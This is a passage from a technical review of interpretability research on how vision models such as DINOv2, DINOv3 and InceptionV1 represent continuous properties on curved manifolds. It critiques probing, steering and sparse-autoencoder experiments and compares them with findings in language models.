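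They first listed, for each frame, the frames with the most similar activations and those with the closest camera poses, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about 0.38 on frames far apart in the video, which is about as high as models trained specifically to reconstruct 3D scenes, although neither DINO model had learned from camera positions or depth. The overlap shows that nearby viewpoints tend to have nearby activations, but not how the activations are arranged over longer distances.

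A stricter test used vector arithmetic. If z is the activation for a frame and ΔP the camera's motion between two frames, there might be one fixed matrix W such that

ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁)

everywhere in the room. The researchers measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. DINOv2 scored −0.28, DINOv3 −0.26 and raw pixels −5.29.

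The flat circle shows why curvature would cause this. At 0 degrees, a small turn moves the activation up. The same turn moves it left at 90 degrees and down at 180 degrees. The changes at 0 and 180 degrees are opposite vectors, so no single matrix can map both to "turned by 10 degrees". Likewise, one step forward in a room could change the activation in different directions depending on where the camera is.

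The failure could have causes other than curvature. A matrix with hundreds of inputs can overfit a limited number of frames and then predict badly on new ones. Motions in space also don't add like ordinary vectors. Chen and colleagues describe each movement from the camera's own point of view, so "one metre forward" moves a north-facing camera and a south-facing camera in opposite directions through the room. Even a flat map of the room would fail the test if the camera turned far enough.

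The next experiment suggests that this second problem is fairly small, at least in some rooms. Chen and colleagues trained a small network φ, which they call the Poincaré adapter, to transform each activation before the subtraction:

ΔP ≈ W(φ(z₂) − φ(z₁)).

The adapter processes only one frame at a time, so it must map each viewpoint to a point in a new space where equal movements correspond to equal differences. With the adapter, DINOv2's average R² over three rooms rose to about 0.65, while raw pixels still scored below zero. The target is unchanged and the adapted activations still have to obey vector arithmetic, so the improvement must come from reshaping the activations.

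These three rooms were unusually favourable. Across 707 scenes from the same dataset, DINOv2's R² was above zero in 31% and above 0.3 in only 3%. In ten scenes from another dataset with more accurate recorded poses, the shares were 80% and 50%, so some of the failures may come from errors in the pose data. The adapter also learned from the true camera poses, so a good fit shows that a moderately flexible function can recover the pose, not that the model already contains a neat map of the room. Results in unfamiliar rooms are more convincing. When the researchers trained adapters on 200 rooms, R² was positive in about half of 31 new rooms, compared with 18% when they trained on five.

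Rotation was easier to recover than movement. Chen and colleagues tried 3,328 versions of the adapter, and R² was positive for rotation in 88% of them but for the distance moved in only 27%. When a camera turns by a given angle, how far each point shifts in the picture depends only on where it appears and on the lens. When the camera moves sideways by a distance t, a point at depth Z shifts in proportion to t/Z. Doubling both t and Z leaves the shift unchanged, so the distance can't be recovered without some idea of how large things usually are.

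The researchers also trained 25 versions of DINOv2 on a single video of a walk. Most had similar neighbour scores, between 0.35 and 0.42, but with the adapter their R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Even across four identical training runs, R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. This kind of training seems to be fairly consistent in which viewpoints it places close together, but the finer geometry varies from run to run.

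Intrinsic dimension was less informative. A picture of a motionless room depends on six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation, so activations that vary smoothly with them can't have more than six dimensions. The TwoNN estimates were higher, at 9.2 for DINOv2 and 10.8 for DINOv3, probably because of video noise and the limits of the estimator. Raw pixels gave 5.0, so a value near six wouldn't show that a model has learned about space.

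### Colour and rotated images

Hue is also circular, running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hue forms a closed curve in three models that process both images and text. The curve isn't an even circle, because hues that English speakers call "green" lie close together. The paper attributes this to language. But the hue scale it uses isn't perceptually even, and people also find many of its greens hard to tell apart. Measuring the same hues in DINOv2, which was trained without text, would help to show whether language is responsible.

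Colour also shows how easy it is to find support for a chosen shape. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) compares three rival descriptions of colour, one based on hue, saturation and brightness, one on perceived differences, and one on how cells in the eye combine their signals. For nine colours of equal saturation and brightness, linear readouts from twelve vision models recovered the coordinates of all three almost perfectly, with R² of 0.98 to 0.99 at best. Raw pixels reached 0.70 to 0.95. The three descriptions place these nine colours in nearly the same arrangement, so any readout that fits one will also fit the others. More pictures of the same nine colours wouldn't separate the descriptions, though colours that also vary in saturation and brightness might.

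*Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (2025) measured how differently each model represents every pair of nine colours. It found the same symmetrical pattern in many models, which it attributes to the symmetry of the chosen colours. Colours evenly spaced around a ring will produce something like a ring in almost any model that responds smoothly to colour, so uneven spacing in the representation is more informative than the ring itself.

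The evidence about rotated images is even more limited. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) measured how similar a picture's activation is to that of a rotated copy. Similarity fell as the rotation angle increased in all five models tested, most steeply for DINOv2's class token. The activation therefore moves away from its starting point, but a straight line, an arc or a scattered path could all produce this decline. Showing that the path is a loop would require comparing every pair of angles and following the activation through a full turn.

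### Parts of objects

Some results concern parts of objects, which have no true geometry to compare the representations with. In their post for Goodfire, Fel and colleagues describe a DINOv3 block that is active on hands holding something, with one region for the wrist and a gradual transition to the fingertips. Another block is active on arches in both viaducts and churches. In a video of a wolf, positions within the blocks follow its tail, ears, face and legs as it moves. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) reports that researchers had already found, by hand, paths in InceptionV1 along which the number of fruit, the number of people or the blur of foliage changed.

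Fel and colleagues studied one DINOv3 block that responds to cabbages and cauliflowers. They chose points along paths through the block's contributions and generated an image to match each point. The images changed gradually from leaves to florets. However, the target points also changed gradually, so the images would probably change fairly smoothly even if the block contained two separate concepts. A more informative test would be to check whether real patches fill the space between cabbage and cauliflower or leave a gap.

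As with the DINOv2 maps, gradual colours on a photograph are weak evidence by themselves. Fel and colleagues measured smoothness directly and found that maps of where blocks are active were about five times smoother with four directions per block than with one. Part of this difference comes from comparing a block's length with a single direction's weight. When a vector moves around a circle, its length stays constant while each of its coordinates rises and falls, so the map of length tends to be smoother.

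The researchers could test the hand block much as they tested lighting. The distance from the wrist is known for every point on the surface of a rendered hand, so they could check whether the block's coordinates predict it for new hands in new poses.

### A model whose features looked discrete

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained an SAE on Dora-VAE, a model that compresses and reconstructs three-dimensional shapes. Dora-VAE represents each shape by thousands of vectors, each tied to a point on the shape. Because position in space is continuous, the researchers expected a few features whose strength would rise steadily along each axis. Instead, most atoms were active in stripes, either inside a certain region or at regular intervals along an axis.

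Miao and colleagues then removed atoms gradually and measured the damage to the reconstructed shape, in 848,000 trials on 53,000 objects. The error typically changed little at first, rose sharply over a short interval and then levelled off. Parts of the shape vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of moving there continuously. They conclude that the model represents position through features that are essentially on or off.

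An SAE would also produce stripes if it split a continuous curve into separate atoms, as it does with curve orientation in InceptionV1. Repeated stripes in particular are consistent with harmonics. If part of a vector varies as cos 6x along the x-axis, an atom pointing in that direction is active wherever cos 6x is large, which happens at regular intervals. Dora-VAE converts positions into a positional encoding before processing them, and such encodings often consist of waves like this.

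The sudden changes could come from the model's decoder, which classifies each point in space as inside or outside the shape. That classification can flip abruptly even when the activation changes smoothly. Removing an atom also moves the activation in a straight line, possibly away from the curve.

A more direct test would be to slide one part of a shape slowly along an axis and record the vectors without using the SAE. The vectors should stay nearly still and then jump if position is represented discretely, but move steadily along a curve if it is represented continuously.

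## Does the model use these shapes?

Sliding part of a shape along an axis and recording Dora-VAE's vectors would show how the model represents position, but not whether the rest of the network uses that representation. A vision model could carry an edge's angle through all its layers without any of them using it.

Researchers can make three claims about a shape, each stronger than the last. The first is that the shape is present in the activations. To show this, they vary a property such as the angle of an edge and check that the activations follow a curve, as they did with InceptionV1. The second is that changing the shape changes the output. They can test this by editing an activation while the model runs and letting the remaining layers finish. The third is that later layers compute with the shape. To show this, they must work out what those layers do with a position on the curve, either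 from the weights or by correctly predicting the effects of many edits.

An edit can change the output even if no later layer computes with the shape. For example, a later layer might respond only to the coordinate r cos θ of the flat circle. Rotating the activation from 0 to 90 degrees lowers this coordinate from r to zero, which changes the output. But the layer responds identically at 60 and −60 degrees, so it uses only one axis of the circle, not the angle.

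Some of the shapes found so far are in a model's final layer, so no later layer can use them. Fel and colleagues found the lighting and shadow blocks in the final layer of DINOv3, whose activations go directly to whatever a user attaches, such as a linear probe. To find out whether DINOv3 itself computes with lighting, researchers would have to look for these blocks in a middle layer.

### Removing the directions that carry depth

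In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that encode depth in DINOv2, MAE and iBOT, three vision transformers trained without labels. MAE (masked autoencoder) learned by filling in the pixels of hidden patches, and iBOT's training combines elements of the other two.

The researchers joined each patch's activations from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 into one list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a linear probe to predict the patch's distance from the camera, sorted into 256 ranges, and decomposed the probe's weights as

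W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly they can affect the probe's output. Zhou and colleagues either kept only the first k directions or removed only those. They then applied the same probe to the result without retraining it.

With all directions kept, the probe's estimate was within 25% of the true depth for 91.6% of pixels in DINOv2 and 60.3% in MAE. Keeping 32 directions preserved more than 98% of MAE's score, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. Accuracy fell below 18% when the researchers removed the leading directions or kept a random set instead.

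That drop is less impressive than it looks, because the probe depends mostly on the leading directions by construction. It has to fail without them, even if other directions contain the same information about depth. A new probe trained on activations with the leading directions removed would show whether they do. The random control is also too easy to beat, since 64 random directions out of 4,096 keep only about 1.6% of an activation's squared length on average, and the probe was trained on inputs of the original size.

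The scores for the directions that were kept are more informative. But the probe has only 256 outputs, so it can depend on at most 256 directions, and the 64 should be compared with 256, not 4,096. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the training from three random starting points. DINOv2's leading 16 directions were nearly the same each time, while those beyond about the 64th varied a lot.

The researchers acknowledge that a linear method struggles with strongly nonlinear structure. They estimated how much it misses by training a nonlinear probe that still looks at one patch at a time. Accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 93.3% for DINOv2 and from 60.3% to 63.9% for MAE. A decoder that also combines information from different patches reached 94.8% for DINOv2 and 70.2% for MAE.

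The small gain for DINOv2 suggests that most of its information about depth is linearly readable, but the information could still lie on a curve. Information can be both linearly readable and curved, as with the direction a surface faces, which is a point on a sphere. If the activations form such a sphere, a linear probe can read its three coordinates perfectly without revealing the curvature.

Probes on single layers of DINOv2 read surface orientation best at layer 18, depth at layer 21 and object categories at layer 24, the last. The final layers may use depth to identify objects, or they may just overwrite it. To find out, researchers could remove the depth directions at layer 18, run the remaining six layers, and check whether recognition suffers more than it does after removing equally strong directions unrelated to depth. Zhou and colleagues gave the edited activations straight to the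 probe without running the later layers, so their study tests what can be read from the activations but not what the model uses.

### Why a straight path leaves the curve

To steer from activation h₀ to activation h₁, the usual method follows the straight line

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering instead starts with a function s that turns a coordinate, such as an angle, into a point on a fitted curve. It interpolates between the coordinates u₀ and u₁ of the two activations and follows the path

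s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

On a circle of radius r, the midpoint of the straight line between two points Δ degrees apart lies r cos(Δ/2) from the centre. If the points are 10 degrees apart, this distance is 0.4% less than the radius, so small straight edits stay close to the circle. At 90 degrees it is 29% less, and at 180 degrees the line passes through the centre.

A point inside the circle could still be natural. If fainter edges lie closer to the centre, the midpoint between two edges 90 degrees apart could represent an edge halfway between them at 71% of their strength.

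This doesn't work for a loop with several harmonics, like the one for curve orientation in InceptionV1. At the midpoint of the line between two orientations Δ apart, harmonic ω equals its value at the halfway orientation times cos(ωΔ/2). For two curves 90 degrees apart, the first harmonic is therefore at 71% of its usual size, the second is zero, and the third has its sign reversed. If contrast scales all the harmonics equally, no curve produces this combination at any contrast. Later layers then receive an input unlike any in training, and their response is hard to predict.

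### Steering a simulated car

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of steering. It shares several authors with *Structuring Sparsity*. Its only test on images is Goodfire's experiment with the simulated car, which it describes in detail.

The network is tiny by current standards. A convolutional encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent layer, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, combines these numbers with the driver's action (push left, push right or do nothing), and a decoder draws the next frame. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the encoder's activations over 100 runs, averaged them within narrow ranges of the car's position and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve nearly closes on itself because the encoder's activations are similar at the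 wall at one end of the valley and the goal at the other.

They then moved the encoder's activation in 20 steps from near the bottom of the valley to the goal at the top of the hill, once along the curve and once in a straight line. Only the path along the curve produced a smooth climb.

To measure this, they needed to describe the model's output as a set of probabilities over positions. They computed the probability of position b from the activation v as

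p_b ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5),

where μ_b is the point on the fitted curve for that position. Next, they compared distances between activations with distances between these probabilities, following the curve of probabilities from one position to the other. When they also measured the activation distance along its curve, the correlation was 0.996. With straight-line distances between activations, it was only 0.06.

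The 0.996 figure provides very little evidence about the network's behaviour. The "output" here is calculated from distances to the fitted curve, without using the recurrent layer or decoder. So an activation that moves steadily along the curve will shift the probabilities steadily, whatever the rest of the network does.

The low correlation for straight-line distance, 0.06, is more useful as a description of the curve. It suggests that the curve folds back on itself much more than a circle does. For points spread evenly over one full turn of a circle, the correlation between distance along the circle and straight-line distance is about 0.63.

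Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. For 30 pairs of positions, they chose a smooth sequence of probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The path they found was on average 0.29 from the fitted curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line and 0.20 for the path designed to follow the curve. But the formula also makes this result likely, because the probabilities encode how far an activation is from each of 128 known points. Those distances are enough to locate it, just as a GPS receiver can find its position from its distances to satellites.

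The decoded frames are better evidence because the decoder wasn't used to fit the curve. They show that the rest of the network handles activations on the curve well and some of those off it poorly. However, the published frames cover only one pair of positions. A proper measurement would locate the car in the decoded frames for many pairs and compare its position with the intended one.

The encoder ends in a LayerNorm, so its activations lie on a sphere or an ellipsoid, and any straight line between two of them cuts through the inside. Part of the damage could come from leaving this surface rather than from leaving the curve for position. Comparing against a straight path whose points are rescaled to lie on the surface would also help separate the two effects.

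The paper's tests on the language model Llama 3.1 8B used the model's real output. Wurgaft and colleagues asked questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and steered the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. At each step they measured the distance

−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

between the model's probabilities p and the closest point q on a curve fitted to its unedited outputs. The distance is zero if the two are identical. Added up over the path, it came to 0.34 for manifold steering and 0.93 for straight lines with days of the week, and to 5.21 and 13.49 with people's ages. Across four tasks, manifold steering stayed 2.8 times closer to the natural outputs on average.

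The comparison isn't quite fair, because straight-line steering replaced the whole activation of 4,096 numbers, while manifold steering changed only 64 principal components and left the rest of the activation as the prompt had produced it. Some of manifold steering's advantage could come from disturbing less of the activation. A straight line within the same 64 components would be a better baseline.

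### Pretzels, hats and coffee

Fel and colleagues tried steering Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a large image generator. They trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16 directions per block on the model and picked out blocks that seemed to control a recognisable concept. For one of these blocks, they prompted SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and ran four denoising steps while holding the block's contribution at a chosen value. Changing the value changed how the pretzel looked. They chose values from contributions they had observed, so the edit had a natural end point, as steering towards an archetype would.

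For hats, men and coffee, they explored the blocks more systematically with a self-organising map, also called a Kohonen map. This method lays a flexible grid over a cloud of points. Each node of the grid has a position w in activation space. For every observed point x, the method finds the nearest node and moves it and its neighbours on the grid a little towards x:

w ← w + ηh(x − w).

Here η is the step size, and h is largest for the nearest node and decreases with distance from it on the grid. After many repetitions, the nodes are spread through the cloud and neighbouring nodes are close together. Fel and colleagues set the block to each node in turn and generated an image. Nearby nodes tended to give similar images.

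These results support the claim that changing a block changes the output, but the evidence is mostly pictures that the reader has to judge, and Fel and colleagues report no measure of success for them. Every edit also uses a prompt for a pretzel, so it isn't surprising that the edited images still show one. Two controls would make the variation between images stronger evidence. One would set the block to unnatural values, which should produce worse pretzels if the block's natural values matter. The other would make equally large changes outside the block, which should change other things, such as the plate or the background, if the block is specific to pretzels.

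The grid's nodes are close to averages of nearby points, so if the points form a ring, some nodes may end up in the hole. Measuring each node's distance to the nearest observed contribution would reveal this.

The axes of the grid don't correspond to separate properties of the image. Moving along a row might change a hat's shape and colour together. Fel and colleagues explain that meaningful axes would amount to two concepts, each with its own direction. But coordinates on a curved surface can also be meaningful, as latitude and longitude are on a globe. Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama along a curved surface that represented a grid of words, and could change the row while leaving the column almost unchanged. They knew the grid in advance and used it to fit the surface. A self-organising map is fitted without that information, so nothing makes its axes line up with properties that people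 would name.

Single SAE atoms can steer image generators too. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) describes SAEs for SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only a few denoising steps. The researchers trained them on the changes that the network's transformer layers make to the activations during single-step generation. Switching on individual atoms changed the image in interpretable ways. The same SAEs also worked without retraining when SDXL Turbo took four steps, and in the base version of SDXL. This is evidence that the atoms aren't tied to one narrow setting. Fel and colleagues' steering experiment includes no similar test for blocks.

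Olson and colleagues also steered an earlier version of Stable Diffusion with SAE atoms, but they edited the output of the text encoder, which processes the prompt. This changes the image network's input, so it provides little evidence about how that network represents a hat.

Fel and colleagues argue that isolated directions can't follow a curved surface within a concept, but they don't report steering the same concepts with an SAE. A fair test would let the SAE use several atoms at once. One atom can only make its own contribution stronger or weaker, but a group of atoms can reproduce many positions on a surface if a researcher copies their weights from real images. A block's advantage is probably that it gathers the relevant directions in one place, which makes the surface easier to find and follow.

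### Reading the weights

Steering experiments don't examine how the later layers compute their outputs. To show that a layer computes with a shape, researchers can look at how the layer's weights combine the activations that form the shape. Cammarata and colleagues did this for InceptionV1's curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*, which is still one of the most detailed accounts of a computation inside a vision model.

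They found that a curve detector mostly receives positive weights from earlier neurons that prefer similar orientations and negative weights from those that prefer opposite ones. The pattern turns with the detector's own preferred orientation. In a simplified form, the input to a detector for orientation φ is

Σⱼ w(φ − θⱼ) aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the response of an earlier neuron that prefers orientation θⱼ. The weight w depends only on the difference between the two orientations, so the layer treats the earlier neurons as points around a circle.

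This weighted sum acts on each harmonic separately. Suppose eight earlier neurons prefer evenly spaced orientations, and each responds with 0.5 cos δ + cos 2δ to a curve δ degrees from its preferred orientation. If the weights follow w(δ) = cos δ, the sum keeps the first harmonic and cancels the second. A detector with these weights would distinguish an arch from a bowl, even though the second harmonic, the strongest part of its input, is the same for both. The real weights follow this pattern only roughly, and the model then sets negative sums to zero, which creates new harmonics.

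There is good evidence that this part of InceptionV1 computes with the circle of orientations in the preceding layers. This evidence does not cover how later layers use the curve detectors. Fel and colleagues describe the detectors as reading from the loop that their block recovered, but they infer this from how both respond to drawn curves, not from the weights.

Researchers have traced computations on circles in language models that do arithmetic, but steering experiments on vision models haven't reached this level of detail. Wurgaft and colleagues edited only quantities that appear directly in the output. They leave intermediate quantities to future work and give the example of a model that determines an object's shape to predict its weight.

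In a vision transformer, the attention weights would be a natural place to look. A head compares two patches by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other. Suppose that each patch contains an edge, and that the edge's angle lies on a flat circle with coordinates a = (cos θ, sin θ). This part of the score is then aᵢᵀMaⱼ, where M is a 2 × 2 matrix that we can calculate from the head's query and key weights. If M is a rotation by some angle γ, the score equals

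cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − γ),

which depends only on the difference between the two angles. With γ = 0, the head would attend most strongly to patches whose edges have the same angle, which could help it follow an outline from patch to patch.

If M instead keeps only one coordinate, the head uses one axis rather than the circle. Researchers could calculate M for every head in the next layer of DINOv2 or DINOv3, then change one patch's angle on the circle and check whether attention shifts as the formula predicts.

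## What carries over between language models and vision models?

Researchers have found attention heads that rotate one curve to line it up with another, but in a language model rather than a vision model. Such mechanisms are easier to find with text, because a question like "what day is two days after Monday?" has one right answer, which the model gives in a word.

### Days, line lengths and sums

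In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE atoms by direction and found that in some groups' reconstructions, the days or months lay around a circle in calendar order. To test whether models use these circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. But GPT-2, which has the same circles, answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

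*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, predicts where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters are in the current line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six axes hold 95% of its variance. Removing these axes seriously harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the current count with a different one along these axes changed whether the model broke the line.

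The third case is an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It represents the sum on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than the 12 months. When the researchers copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, it gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too large are counted as correct.

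In vision models, as in language models, a successful edit along a curve doesn't show that the model calculates by moving along it. Engels and colleagues' edits show that later layers read the day or month from its circle, but not that the model adds by moving around that circle. Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the layer where Llama 3.1 8B combines the two inputs. It appeared only several layers later, though the models in the two studies aren't identical.

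### Following a shape through the computation

To tell whether a line is nearly full, Claude 3.5 Haiku compares the current character count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the line-break tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each count and each width, and found that the directions for a count and the matching width are only weakly aligned in the activations (cosine similarity of at most about 0.25). One attention head's query and key weights rotate the count and width curves so that a count of i lines up almost perfectly with a width slightly larger than i. The head therefore attends to the line break when the line is almost full. Other heads use different offsets, and together they distinguish distances that one head would confuse, such as 5 and 17 characters from the end.

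This is also a good explanation of why the count has to lie on a curve. If counts and widths lay on a single axis, linear weights could only stretch or shift them, and the attention score would be a product of two numbers that keeps rising with the count. The score can peak at a chosen difference between count and width only if there are two or more axes.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 MLP neurons in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector whose angle represents the sum. Two of the neurons distinguish odd from even, and without them the model gave more probability to answers next to the right one.

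InceptionV1's code for curve orientation also combines coarse and fine harmonics, but Fel and colleagues didn't remove a harmonic to see which orientations later layers would fail to distinguish. *Curve Circuits* comes closest to the language results because it explains from the weights how the network detects curves. But no one has traced a curved representation in a vision model through the components that transform it to a specific output. This is partly because InceptionV1 classifies objects, and none of its classes depends on whether a curve faces 30 or 40 degrees.

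Even the language results have gaps. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they had to exaggerate the number circles tenfold to steer the model along them. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its number circles closer to perfect circles, without any feedback on its answers. Its accuracy on questions about months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about the same as after ordinary training on the correct answers. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy was only 37.3%. Training towards the shape must have changed something outside those circles that the model needed.

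Gram anchoring also directly trains the arrangement of DINOv3's activations. Todd and colleagues' copying test would be a useful way to check any claim that a better arrangement explains better performance.

### Words and patches

Text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. No word falls between "Monday" and "Tuesday", so it isn't obvious that a point between them on the circle of weekdays means anything. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Tuesday" shift the activation towards Monday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

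Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times caused a shift of at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. When they steered around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

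Gupta and colleagues didn't test continuous concepts such as colour, so this is weak evidence against continuous curves in vision. But it suggests a test that is easy to run with images. We can draw edges at angles between those used to fit the curve and check whether their activations fill the gaps along it. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the effect of steering depends on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues had found that the output changed smoothly around the weekday circle when they edited a late layer, close to the output. The same edits in an early layer made it change in steps.

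Text also allows clean comparisons. Gupta and colleagues took passages that ended in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six, keeping the preceding words the same. Changing the passage mostly moved the seven points together without rotating them, so subtracting their average reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. It is harder to change only one thing in a photograph. Turning an object also changes its outline and shadow, so the best-controlled vision experiments use drawings and rendered scenes.

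Attention also differs between the two kinds of model. In language models like Llama, a token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, so researchers can often predict which token will hold a given piece of information. For example, the line-break token stores the width of a line, and the last token of an addition question holds the sum. In a vision transformer, every patch can usually attend to every other patch. Evidence about a rabbit can therefore spread to patches far from it, and editing the rabbit's own patches may have little effect even if the network uses that evidence.

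A character's position in a line is a single number, but the character count occupies about six linear dimensions. Patch position in an image requires two numbers, and in DINOv2's last layers it occupies only about two dimensions. This difference may depend on how many values the model has to tell apart. If 150 counts were packed along a straight line, noise would make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish, so a longer, more twisted path helps. Haiku's representation of the characters remaining covers a smaller range, and two axes hold 92% of its variance. DINOv2 has only 16 positions along each side of the image, and its last layers don't keep them all distinct.

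### What happens to the usual tools?

Linear probes carry over most easily because they need only activations and labels. In vision, the labels often apply to patches. Neighbouring patches look very similar, so training and test patches should come from different images. Position can also confound the results. In photographs of rooms, the floor near the camera is usually at the bottom, so a probe for depth can predict it partly from a patch's position.

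A good linear fit doesn't rule out a curve. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the character count linearly with an R² of 0.985, although the counts lie on a twisting path. Half a circle is enough to produce such a score. If activations are spread evenly over angles θ from −90 to 90 degrees, the best linear prediction of θ is a multiple of sin θ, and its R² is

96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

When activations lie on a full circle, a linear probe that predicts the angle directly can reach an R² of at most 6/π², or about 0.61, because the angle jumps from 360 to 0 degrees while the activation hardly changes. A probe that predicts cos θ and sin θ separately fits the full circle perfectly. Engels and colleagues trained their probes this way, and the same method is the better choice for finding edge angles in a vision model.

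To make a steering vector, researchers typically average the activations for two contrasting sets of inputs and subtract one average from the other. If the activations lie on a curve, the effect of adding this vector depends on the starting point. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday's activation to Tuesday's. But adding the same vector to Thursday's activation moves it 18 degrees back towards Wednesday, rather than forward to Friday, and far outside the circle. In vision models, we also have to choose which image patches to edit.

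Automatic labelling, in which a language model guesses a feature's meaning from examples, is easier for text because the examples are already words. For images, the labeller must either take the images as input or rely on captions, which lose detail. Highlighted patches can also lead to wrong labels, as with DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features.

Curves are hard to label automatically even when the examples are words. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. The automatic labels for the 23 SAE features that reconstruct this curve include words beginning with "Hor", terms about statistical correlation and boundaries between XML tags, but none is about rhyme. It might work better to show the labeller examples in order along the curve and ask what changes. This should also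 work for images, if the method has already found the curve.

Transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, predict the output of an MLP layer from its input through a small number of active features, so researchers can see which inputs lead to which outputs. The method should need little change for a vision transformer, because its MLP layers process each token separately, as in a language model. In a convolutional network like InceptionV1, the output at one position depends on a neighbourhood of input positions, so the transcoder would need the whole neighbourhood as input.

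A transcoder can turn a calculation on curves into a long list of special cases. When two numbers are added, their last digits can form 100 possible pairs, so a transcoder with one feature per pair would need 100 features for part of what 28 neurons do in Llama. Gurnee and colleagues faced a similar problem with a crosscoder, a related tool that covers several layers. Ten of its features traced the character-count curve well, but describing the computation through separate features and their interactions imposed what they call a "complexity tax". Still, they had made little progress with probes and edits before they looked at the features. Transcoders also leave out attention, which performs much of the computation here. In Haiku's first layer, each important head contributes a nearly straight piece, and the pieces add up to a curve.

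Researchers can also read an intermediate layer of a language model by passing its activations directly through the output head, the final matrix that gives every word a score. This is often called the logit lens. If the activation lies on a flat circle, the circle's contribution to a word's score has the form

A cos(θ − φ),

with A and φ fixed for each word. Each score peaks at one angle, so a list of the top words makes a continuous circle look like a few separate concepts.

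For InceptionV1 or a vision transformer trained on labels, the closest equivalent would give scores for object classes, and only where the activations have the right size and format. The scores might indicate a rabbit but not the direction of the light. DINOv2 has no named outputs. The prototypes it learned in training could serve as a kind of vocabulary, but someone would first have to work out what each one stands for by looking at images that match it.

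### Would blocks work for text and video?

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly, but they haven't tested this. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for the suspicion. It reports that a language model's activations are strongly correlated with the recent context, whereas SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are independent over time. The block penalty has the same weakness, because its derivation assumes that a factor's chance of being present is the same for every token, whatever came before. In a story about a storm, however, a factor for weather is likely to stay active for many sentences.

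Lubana and colleagues instead split each activation into a part that earlier tokens can predict and a part that is new. They report that the predictable part reveals structure over time that SAEs miss. Block size seems less of an obstacle, at least for the character count, whose six main axes would fit easily into a block of 16.

The independence assumption is also wrong for photographs, since neighbouring patches often show the same object under the same light. Block-sparse featurizers still produce fairly smooth maps without information about which patches are neighbours, so the wrong assumption may do less harm in images. A spatial version of Lubana and colleagues' method would have to predict each patch from neighbours on every side, because an image has no natural reading order. It would then describe what the prediction missed.

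## Do the shapes belong to the model or to the method?

A smooth map or a closed loop can come from the model, the images, or the method of analysis. Principal component analysis, for instance, produces wave patterns from almost any data that vary smoothly. To know how much of a shape comes from the model, we need to work out what the same method would find if the model contributed nothing.

### Waves from ordinary detectors

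InceptionV1's curve block is a good test case, because we can calculate what very ordinary neurons would produce. Suppose that n neurons prefer orientations θ₁, …, θₙ at even intervals around the circle, and that they all have the same tuning curve f, each shifted to its own preferred orientation. Neuron j then responds to a curve at orientation θ with f(θ − θⱼ), measured from its average. If all orientations are equally common, the covariance of neurons j and k is

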